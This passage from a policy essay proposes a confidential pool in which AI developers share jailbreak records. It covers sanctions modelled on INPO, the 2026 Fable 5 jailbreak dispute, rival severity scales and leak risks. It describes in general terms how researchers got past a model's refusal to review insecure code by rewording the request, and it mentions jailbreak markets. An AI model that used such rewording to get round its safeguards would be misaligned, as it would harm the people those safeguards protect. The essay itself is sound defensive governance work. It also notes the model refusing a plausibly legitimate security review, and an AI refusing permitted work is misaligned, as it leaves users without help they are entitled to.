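In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives in person. INPO inspected again a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 a small team returned to check progress, and Pate met the two executives privately. After another early inspection in October, INPO improved the rating to 4.

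On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had not discovered this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and the engineers went to the NRC after their complaints to management achieved nothing.

INPO then assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery, and Pate briefed a committee of the company's board. In September 1987 the rating fell back to 5. In December the company refused to show INPO the files from its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to know the facts. The problems described in the files were worse than the company had admitted, and in one interview a witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

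In his letter, Pate blamed the company's leaders as well as the operators. He also asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, five days after forwarding the letter, and the chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology by the local watchdog group TMIA. In August the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The shutdown cost the company far more, about $300 million by a spokesman's estimate.

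Taylor and Wolak present the case as an example of INPO's ability to enforce its recommendations, but the dates suggest that INPO needed a lot of help. More than two years of inspections, letters and private meetings failed to fix the plant, and the executives left only after a regulator had closed it and the losses had mounted. INPO's criticism probably influenced who took the blame, but it is much less clear that embarrassment alone would have forced the executives out.

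Peach Bottom also shows how difficult it is to detect withholding. INPO could send inspectors inside the plant, but it still missed the worst behaviour until employees of another company reported it. A jailbreak pool may never be able to send inspectors into competing developers' offices. It should therefore give employees and contractors a confidential way to report breaches, and its members should promise not to retaliate against anyone who does.

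American nuclear plants became more reliable after Three Mile Island. Unplanned shutdowns happened less often, and INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. But Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, standard procedures and new financial incentives, so INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain.

One argument is that nuclear companies have an unusually strong reason to police one another, because electricity can come from other sources and one accident could lead the public to close every plant. Banks feel less of this pressure, the argument goes, because the economy can't do without them. AI developers probably fall between the two, since only the worst scandals would threaten them all.

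### A ladder of sanctions

Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions suits a jailbreak pool because many breaches will be minor or accidental. A pool might use six steps.

| Step | When to use it | What the member loses | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A late record, or a small storage fault | Nothing yet, but the warning stays on file | It fixes the problem within 30 days |
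| Delayed access | Repeated lateness | It receives routine records a week after the others | Three months of sharing on time |
| Loss of full prompts | A failed storage audit | It receives only general warnings and fixes | It passes a new audit |
| Suspension | Proven withholding, or refusal to admit auditors | All routine data for a fixed period | It serves the suspension and hands over what it held back |
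| Expulsion | A deliberate leak, or repeated forbidden use | Its membership | It can reapply after two years |
| Public notice | An expulsion that customers or governments need to know about | Its reputation | The pool publishes a correction if an appeal succeeds |

The pool should immediately expel a member that sold prompts to an outsider, just as Microsoft removed DPTech without announcing any lesser penalty first. If a member's marked copy becomes public and nobody knows how it leaked, the pool could withhold full prompts from that member while it investigates. It should call this a precaution and set a date for reviewing it, so that a victim of theft doesn't suffer the same stigma as a company that leaked on purpose.

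Members that report their own mistakes quickly should face a lighter penalty. After a leak, other members need to know immediately which prompts got out, and a company that expects to be expelled will be tempted to wait and hope nobody notices. The penalty shouldn't be reduced if the member reports the mistake only after an auditor has asked for its files.

Public notice comes last because the pool can't take it back. The notice should describe the breach without describing the jailbreak. It would let customers and governments respond to a company that no longer cares what the other members think. But it could lead to lawsuits, so the pool should use it only when the evidence would withstand scrutiny outside the pool.

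### Who gets hurt by an expulsion?

Expelling a company also takes protection away from its users, who did nothing wrong, and from anyone an attacker might harm with its model. This problem is more serious for AI than it was for Microsoft. When Microsoft removed DPTech, DPTech's customers could still install Microsoft's own fix, but users of an expelled AI developer have no other company to repair the model.

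Supporters of expulsion could reply that the threat of it protects more people than it harms, because it keeps the other members sharing. That is reasonable if expulsions are rare, but it is a weak defense if members know of a jailbreak that gets an expelled company's model to help make a biological weapon and don't warn the company.

A better response is to keep sending an expelled company urgent warnings and tested fixes. This weakens the penalty, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the fixes are worth 1 point a month to the company. If caught, it then loses 2 points a month instead of 3, and the threshold for sharing becomes 2 / (2 + 2*q). With *q* at 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.8. That increase seems acceptable for the sake of protecting the public, as long as the company still loses the full prompts and the routine data.

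Some fixes reveal the flaw they repair, so sharing them with a company the pool expelled for leaking is risky. The pool's staff could instead test the company's model themselves and tell the company only that its model is vulnerable and which safeguard to strengthen. Microsoft similarly puts partners it considers risky in its lowest tier, where they receive general information but no proof-of-concept code. If even a general warning would let an outsider rebuild the attack, the pool may have to wait until its members have deployed their fixes before warning the company.

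### Who would judge?

Microsoft alone decides whether a partner has broken the rules, which is quick but gives partners little protection against a mistake. In a pool of rivals, the members usually pay for the staff and sit on the board, so an accused company's competitors would decide its case while the company helped pay the investigators.

INPO never fully solved this problem. Its founders considered a board from outside the industry, but chose utility executives after others argued that the utilities wouldn't regard outsiders as legitimate. Even so, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. The slides also list ways to pressure a member that don't depend on embarrassment, including going to its board and giving it a rating that affects its insurance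 premiums.

Government involvement doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If a regulator relies on the pool to find problems and the pool relies on the regulator to punish them, each can assume the other is enforcing the rules.

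Expelling a member would hurt a small pool's finances more than it would have hurt INPO's. At the end of 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of an American nuclear plant, so losing one utility's dues would not have ruined INPO. If six AI developers paid equal dues, expelling one would cost the pool a sixth of its income. Members could pay three years in advance and forfeit the money if expelled, so that no company could escape a ruling by threatening to stop paying.

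The pool's staff could issue warnings and short delays, since speed matters more than formal procedure for small penalties. Suspensions and expulsions should go to a panel of outsiders, possibly the same people who judge applications. The panel could examine secret detection methods on the accused company's behalf, so the pool wouldn't have to reveal where its marks and decoys are. The company would still see the leaked text, the dates and the rule it allegedly broke.

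The panel would also need a way to deal with members that ignore its rulings. As a last resort, INPO could take its case to a regulator with the power to close a plant, but referring every breach to the government would make members afraid to admit mistakes. Pate waited until a company had resisted for three years. A jailbreak pool should act sooner when lives are at risk. Its rules should list the breaches it will refer, so that members can report others without fear.

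## Who decides how serious a shared jailbreak is?

Members of a pool need to agree on which jailbreaks to fix first and when one is bad enough to justify withdrawing a model. They will often disagree, because a high rating hurts the company whose model has the flaw far more than it hurts anyone else. In June 2026, a dispute of this kind took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

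### The Fable 5 timeline

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

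- **June 9:** Anthropic released both versions. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of the date several times and that nobody objected.
- **June 11:** In the evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.
- **June 12:** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including its own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.
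- **June 13:** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the government's side of the story on X.
- **June 26:** The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30:** The government lifted the export controls.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned with a new classifier.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says Anthropic did not pay her. She told The Atlantic that Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security issues (quoted in Willison, 2026). When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and they then did some further steps by hand.

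Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All the models it tested, at least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

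### What remains disputed

According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called the government's demand a "reasonable safety request" in the part of the post that Reece (2026) quotes. He denied that the order had anything to do with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

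Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day the order arrived, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and warned that the same standard would keep almost every new model off the market.

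In both accounts, Anthropic wouldn't withdraw the model voluntarily, but it is less clear that the company refused to fix it. Anthropic had reported that it could build a classifier in under an hour but sometimes needed days to deploy one, so it probably could not have deployed a fix within a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

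People also disagree about whether there was a jailbreak. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, because defenders need help repairing code. TheZvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, came to the same conclusion. But Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and it describes the technique as reaching one behaviour inside that margin. Getting past a safeguard by rewording a request is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer does no harm.

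The most important gap concerns the government's other evidence. Nobody has published what the five other companies told officials. According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of a WIRED story, the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly found its own ways past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's tests on weaker models covered the Amazon report, so they can't show whether the NSA found something worse.

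The government's conditions for Fable's return are also disputed. WIRED reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which Anthropic considers impossible. Sacks had asked only for a fix to the reported jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The outcome was much closer to Sacks's version. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also said that personality clashes had contributed to the hasty order. A severity scale would not have prevented those clashes, but it would have given both sides something more specific to argue about.

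### Did Amazon use the Forum's channel?

Amazon and Anthropic were both members of the Frontier Model Forum, so Amazon could have sent Anthropic the report through the Forum's private sharing channel. Meserole had mentioned this channel to Congress five days before Fable's release.

Nobody has said publicly whether it did. Anthropic's statements and Axios' reconstruction don't mention the channel, and as of September the Frontier Model Forum listed no publication about Fable 5. The lack of any mention is weak evidence either way, because exchanges through the channel are confidential. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it did not say who had supplied the report.

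If Amazon did use the channel, the two companies still failed to agree on the jailbreak's severity before officials acted. The Forum had not yet published a severity scale. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so the companies had unusually strong reasons to settle the dispute privately.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

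- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for work at the level of a human expert. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** measures how many different hacking tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
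- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack. The relevant skill is getting results from language models, since capability gain already covers skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted person has kept confidential can score 0, so a leak can raise a rating overnight.

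The graders add up the four scores, and the total puts the jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Graders may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one.

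Anthropic also promises to start deploying protections against the most severe jailbreaks immediately after it confirms their severity. Who grades severity therefore matters, because a developer that takes a week to confirm a rating can delay the start of deployment by that long.

### The Forum's rating framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers hacking. Graders give four ratings from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

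| Rating | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Hacking ability close to that of the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works across at least two unrelated kinds of hacking without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
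| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two ratings measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they produce an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. A zero means that a developer's ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it.

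The Forum is taking comments on the framework until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

Giving capability gain a special role seems wise. Suppose all four of Anthropic's axes run from 0 to 4 and count equally. A public jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, totaling 13. A secret one that does expert-level work on a few targets might score 4 for capability gain and 1, 2 and 0 on the others, totaling 7. Anthropic's rules would let graders raise the second jailbreak's rating but not lower the first's. A ceiling based on capability gain could limit the first rating, and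 a floor could keep the second jailbreak from being rated as trivial.

### What the CNAS proposal adds

CNAS proposed four axes on June 26, before either scale appeared. Three of them largely match the later scales. "Universality" is close to breadth, "unlocks" covers how dangerous the extracted material is and whether attackers could already get it, and "diffusion" covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

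The fourth axis, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single reply from those that survive a long conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself. This matters for hacking because breaking into a network takes many steps, so a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer before the safeguards recover is much less useful than one that lasts for hours. Anthropic's and the Forum's scales have no direct counterpart to depth, so graders using them would have to account for it under another heading, such as breadth or ease of deployment.

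The CNAS proposal also covers more subjects. Anthropic and the Forum rate only hacking jailbreaks, although the Forum's members also share information about biological and other threats. They could therefore share a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons without an agreed way to rate it. However, the CNAS proposal gives no formula for combining its four axes, so two graders who agreed on every axis could still disagree about the overall result.

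A pool would also want to know how many developers a jailbreak affects, which none of these scales rates directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older score that does. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the range of subjects and 30% to the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on three of five companies' models, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores

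1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95 out of 10.

Each term is 10 times a weight times the jailbreak's result, so the first is 10 × 0.25 × 0.6. The score doesn't account for whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so it would be a poor guide to danger. But the number of companies affected is worth recording beside a severity rating, because the pool's staff can use it to work out whom to warn.

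### One jailbreak, two ratings

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how a rating depends on other tools. Log4Shell was a serious weakness in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. It became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. As an illustration, graders might have given the jailbreak 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it found only one flaw, 3 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 8. They could then have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

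If somebody used the same jailbreak on the same model today, the capability gain would be 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The grading would stop there and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if the technique had been published on every hacking forum.

By this standard, Anthropic's tests would also put the Amazon jailbreak at CJS-0. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale after this disputed case. But the standard is reasonable, and CNAS had independently included already-available capabilities in its proposal.

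Anthropic's tests may not be enough to justify a zero. If the code contained simple, known flaws, almost any model could find them. The tests therefore show that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show what the same wording might have achieved on difficult code. A developer should check this before calling a technique harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to the underlying model, and it may well have checked this on harder code, but it hasn't published such a test.

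Graders also need to agree on which tools to compare a jailbroken model with. Suppose one jailbreak works on two developers' models, and no other tool can do what it unlocks. If each developer counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both will rate the jailbreak zero and neither will hurry to fix it. A pool should compare a jailbroken model only with what attackers can get without that jailbreak.

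Even with this rule, ratings can fall while the public becomes less safe. If someone releases a powerful model without safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model will add less to what attackers can do. The lower ratings would be correct, but they would result from a new danger, so the pool should record why a rating fell.

Businesses that use the models may also need their own ratings. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether it led to unauthorized access. A jailbreak that only makes a bakery's chatbot give rude replies could empty an account if the same model had permission to make payments.

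### Who should do the grading?

The affected developer can usually grade a jailbreak fastest, because it knows the model best and can search its own records for signs that anyone has used the technique. But it has a strong incentive to understate the severity, since a high rating can bring bad publicity, a costly repair or even an export control. Researchers who report jailbreaks already complain about developers grading their own flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a case in which a developer judged a claim against its own product. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied, perhaps correctly, that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

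A developer can also have reasons to overstate how serious a jailbreak is. If the pool gives members credit for serious discoveries, each will want its own records to count as serious. A well-defended developer might exaggerate the seriousness of a widespread jailbreak, hoping that its rivals will add clumsy classifiers that annoy their customers. If developers grade the jailbreaks, the finder and any other member should be able to appeal a grade to the pool's staff, who would rerun the attack.

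The finder knows exactly what the technique did and how much work it took. Independent researchers tend to overstate severity because a critical jailbreak earns a larger bounty and more attention. A finder that competes with the developer has another reason to exaggerate, while one that invests in the developer or sells its models may prefer to play the problem down. Amazon had reasons to do both, so its commercial interests are a poor guide to its report's accuracy. A finder whose own model has the same flaw may also keep the rating low until it has a fix. The developer could appeal a finder's rating by showing that ordinary tools produce the same results, as Anthropic tried to do.

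A panel of members would have more expertise than a single researcher and could test the jailbreak on several models. However, its members would be judging a competitor, so they might overstate the flaw in its product. They might also understate everyone's flaws to avoid government intervention, or go easy on one another, expecting the same in return. Excluding the affected developer would only partly solve this, because the remaining members would still be its rivals. Removing the model's name wouldn't help much either, since engineers could often guess it from the model's answers.

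The panel should also avoid deciding whether a rival may keep selling its model, because an agreement among competitors to take a product off the market could break antitrust law. It could rate the jailbreak's severity and leave the response to the developer and the government. Appeals should go to people outside the member companies, since a second panel of rivals would have the same incentives as the first.

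CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, take in jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test variants on models from across the industry and assess their severity. The agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Neither agency sells a competing product, and both can use secret intelligence about what attackers can already do.

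Officials' incentives could bias their ratings too. They will tend to overstate the danger, because the public will blame them for an attack they could have prevented, but hardly anyone will blame them for the useful work a withdrawn model would have done. Political friendships and grudges could push a rating in either direction. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5, and its staff might find it hard to publish a low rating after their superiors had acted on a high one. But Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for government testing, and if testers came to depend on such help, they might hesitate to offend the companies that provided it.

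A developer should be able to appeal a government rating to technical reviewers outside the department that may punish it. The agency would give the reviewers its reasons for the rating in writing and, where possible, an attack they could reproduce. The UK AI Security Institute could offer a second opinion, since it tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. A court could check whether officials had followed the law, but it would probably be too slow to settle a technical dispute while a model was offline.

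### How an appeal could work

A pool would probably do best to let the finder and the developer each propose a rating, and have its own testers decide between them. For the first three days, members would act on the higher of the two ratings, but only take steps they could easily reverse, such as restricting access to the prompt, warning other affected developers and switching on a temporary filter. Withdrawing a model does far more damage if the rating is wrong, so it should normally wait for the testers' decision.

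During those three days, the testers would reproduce the jailbreak, try it on harder tasks and run the same tasks on other available models. This schedule seems realistic for a simple case. On June 12, the day after Amazon called the White House, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. A jailbreak for biological weapons would take longer to grade because testers can't safely try the instructions.

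Either side could then appeal to the outside panel that handles expulsions, and experts in the relevant field would help the panel decide. The appeal should concern a score on a particular axis, such as capability gain, and the panel should be able to raise or lower it. Anthropic's rule against lowering the overall level stops graders from explaining away a bad result, but it shouldn't stop the panel from correcting a mistake in the original scores. The temporary filter would stay on during the appeal unless the panel removed it for blocking too much legitimate work.

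The testers should also regrade a jailbreak whenever a new tool, leak or fix could change how serious it is. They should keep the old rating and its date on file, so that nobody can later accuse a developer of ignoring a critical jailbreak that was minor when they first heard about it.

Secret evidence is the hardest problem for any appeal. If the NSA did find a more serious way past Fable's safeguards, it may have had good reasons not to describe it to Anthropic in a phone call. But a developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified. At least one member of the appeal panel should therefore have the security clearance to examine such evidence and tell the others whether it supports the rating.

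## What happens when restricted data leaks or is published?

When pooled data leaks, people the members meant to exclude can use it, and the members can't take it back. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a leak of jailbreak data pooled by AI developers. The best evidence therefore comes from ordinary software, where several secret collections of flaws have leaked.

### From restricted pool to open access

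Suppose six shops keep a shared file of tricks that get secrets out of their chatbots, and someone steals it. The shops can no longer exclude the thief, but the file isn't open access yet, because he can still exclude everyone else. He may want to keep it secret, since a trick is worth more to him while nobody is fixing it. If the shops haven't noticed the theft, they have no reason to hurry to fix the weaknesses these tricks exploit.

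Restricted data spreads when a thief sells or posts it. AI developers can't take back a prompt once someone has bought it, and each buyer can resell it. A market for jailbreaks already exists. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X.

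Once the jailbreak prompts are on a public site, an attacker needs no skill to find them. The pool's penalties also become much weaker, because members that followed every rule now have no more of the old data than the public does. Expulsion still cuts a member off from future records, but only if the other members keep contributing them.

Developers may stop sharing after a leak. In the earlier game between two developers, the owner of a record lost 2 by sharing it and the recipient gained 5, so sharing could last if each developer gave next month's payoffs a weight of at least 2/5, or 0.4. Suppose that after a leak, each developer expects to lose another 2 whenever it shares, because the new record may escape too. The threshold doubles to 0.8. If the extra expected loss is 3, the owner's total loss equals the recipient's gain, and even very patient developers stop sharing.

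Publication helps small developers outside the pool, who can use the posted prompts to repair their own models. But members lose their head start over attackers, and if they become afraid to share, they also lose the supply of new records.

### The effect on a severity rating

On Anthropic's draft scale, publishing a confidential jailbreak can raise its discoverability score from 0 to the maximum. Suppose again that all four axes run from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability totals 7. When somebody posts it, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, although the model is as vulnerable as before. If the post includes a program that automates the attack, ease of weaponization could also rise to 4, bringing the total to 13.

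A prompt stolen by one person is no longer confidential, but it isn't yet public. The diffusion axis that CNAS proposed handles this stage better than a simple split between confidential and public, because it distinguishes a single skilled team from groups that share methods. A pool should raise the prompt's diffusion rating as soon as it discovers the theft, because the time before publication may be its only chance to repair the models before the prompt spreads.

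### How the risk grows with the pool

Suppose again that each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking the data in a given year. Adding one more member to a pool of *n* then raises the chance of at least one leak by 0.02 × 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Added by one more member |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 12 | 22% | 1.6 points |
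| 30 | 45% | 1.1 points |
| 40 | 55% | 0.9 points |

Admitting a seventh member is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds about 1.8% of the damage a leak would do. If a leak would do 1,000 units of damage, the benefit must exceed about 18 units. A careless newcomer with a 10% chance of leaking adds 8.9 percentage points to the chance of a leak, so its benefit must exceed about 89 units. The benefit should include the protection that the newcomer's own users gain. If members counted only the records a newcomer contributes, they would turn away some weak developers whose admission would make the public safer.

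The figures in the last column fall because a large pool will probably leak anyway. There is still reason to be selective about who joins a large pool, because it usually holds more records that a leak could expose.

Nobody has measured how likely a leak is. As an illustration, if each member had a 2% chance of leaking data each year, a pool of six members would have about a 70% chance of at least one leak in ten years. Members of a pool meant to last should therefore plan for a leak.

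### When leaks are not independent

Rival developers often depend on the same suppliers. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. The tainted versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which makes training data for AI developers. Mercor confirmed the breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The attackers may have obtained details of how several of them train their models, and Meta paused its work with Mercor.

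Suppose half of each member's 2% annual risk comes from a supplier that all the members use. The supplier then has a 1% chance of exposing everyone, and each member has a separate 1% chance of leaking by itself. A pool of six has about a 7% chance of a leak in a year, and a pool of thirty about 27%. These figures are lower than before because some leaks that were separate now happen together. However, a shared breach may do more damage, because every member has to repair its models while dealing with its own break-in.

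A shared system can also add to the members' risks instead of replacing part of them. If the pool stores its records on a central server with its own 2% chance of a break-in, the server adds as much risk as another member would.

One leak can lead to another. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to only about 40 companies. A few people in a private Discord chat reportedly got access the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was partly from information hackers had taken from Mercor.

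David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access. Whoever runs a pool should therefore count the people with access as well as the companies. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the data in a year, the chance of a leak is 3% with 30 engineers and 63% with 1,000 employees.

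Members' risks also differ. If five members each have a 0.5% chance of a leak and the sixth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 12%, close to the figure for six members at 2%. Bringing the sixth member up to the others' standard would cut the total to 3%. Expelling it would cut the total slightly further, to 2.5%, but the pool would lose that member's records and the member's users would lose protection. Helping a careless member improve its security may greatly benefit the others.

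### The end of vendor-sec

Vendor-sec was a private mailing list on which makers of Linux and similar free operating systems discussed security flaws before they became public. According to Openwall's *vendor-sec*, the list began in early 1997, partly to distribute advance notices from CERT, but CERT soon stopped sending them.

On March 3, 2011, the moderator of vendor-sec, a closed mailing list, announced that someone had broken into the server and had probably been reading the list's mail. Meissner (2011), in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists*, dated the break-in to around January 20, though it could have been earlier. He had noticed it only the week before the announcement, so the intruder may have been reading about unfixed flaws for more than a month. The server was old, and the people who ran it no longer had time to keep it secure.

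Meissner had closed the intruder's way back in, but he didn't know how the original break-in had happened. He warned members not to send secret reports to the list for the time being, and asked whether the list was still worth keeping. Between 80 and 100 people received its messages, so a leak by a member had always been possible. He suggested splitting the list into smaller groups or encrypting it.

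The intruder also read the announcement. Within hours he got back into the server and destroyed its installation, and Meissner declared the list dead. Nobody discussing a successor knew whether the stolen messages would become public. One participant pointed out that without a private list, a person who found a flaw would probably warn an arbitrary selection of distributors.

The theft was only part of the reason vendor-sec collapsed. Meissner thought the list had already become less useful because software projects were coordinating more of their own fixes. The need for a private channel remained, however, and linux-distros took over much of vendor-sec's role.

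### The Shadow Brokers

In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, published stolen NSA hacking tools that exploited eight flaws in Windows. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, notes that Microsoft had fixed three of the flaws by the time of the theft, probably in 2012 or 2013. It fixed another in 2014, after attackers had used it, and the other four only after the NSA warned the company in early 2017.

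One of those four was the flaw behind a tool called EternalBlue. The NSA used the tool for more than five years, although some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. According to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, it hit more than 300,000 computers, many belonging to people who hadn't installed the fix.

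Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, Fortune (2017) reported. Unlike a missile, a stolen hacking tool loses much of its power once its targets are repaired. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft's customers about a month to install the fix before the tools became public. An earlier warning might have given them much longer. After the Shadow Brokers first published stolen tools in August 2016, officials decided that the NSA would alert the makers of affected products, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. It is unclear when the agency realized that these four flaws were at risk.

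### Attacks after disclosure

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured what happens when a secret flaw becomes public. Their study, first presented in 2012, used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took files known to exploit particular flaws and looked for copies that people had downloaded before those flaws became public.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of attacks on software flaws, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously known were used that early. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased up to 100,000-fold. Among flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, attacks on 42% appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

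Attackers may now be quicker to attack known flaws. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* reports a CrowdStrike finding that attackers target 88% of known flaws within two days, though the figure probably excludes flaws that nobody ever attacks.

For a pool of shared data, the study is good evidence that publishing a flaw can turn a few targeted attacks into a very large number. It doesn't show that the damage grows by the same factor, since disclosure also leads to fixes and to software that detects the attacks. Attackers also already valued the 18 flaws in the study, so a typical flaw may attract far less interest. A leaked jailbreak is more dangerous than either point suggests if the model's developer has no fix ready, because more attackers learn of it while the model is still vulnerable.

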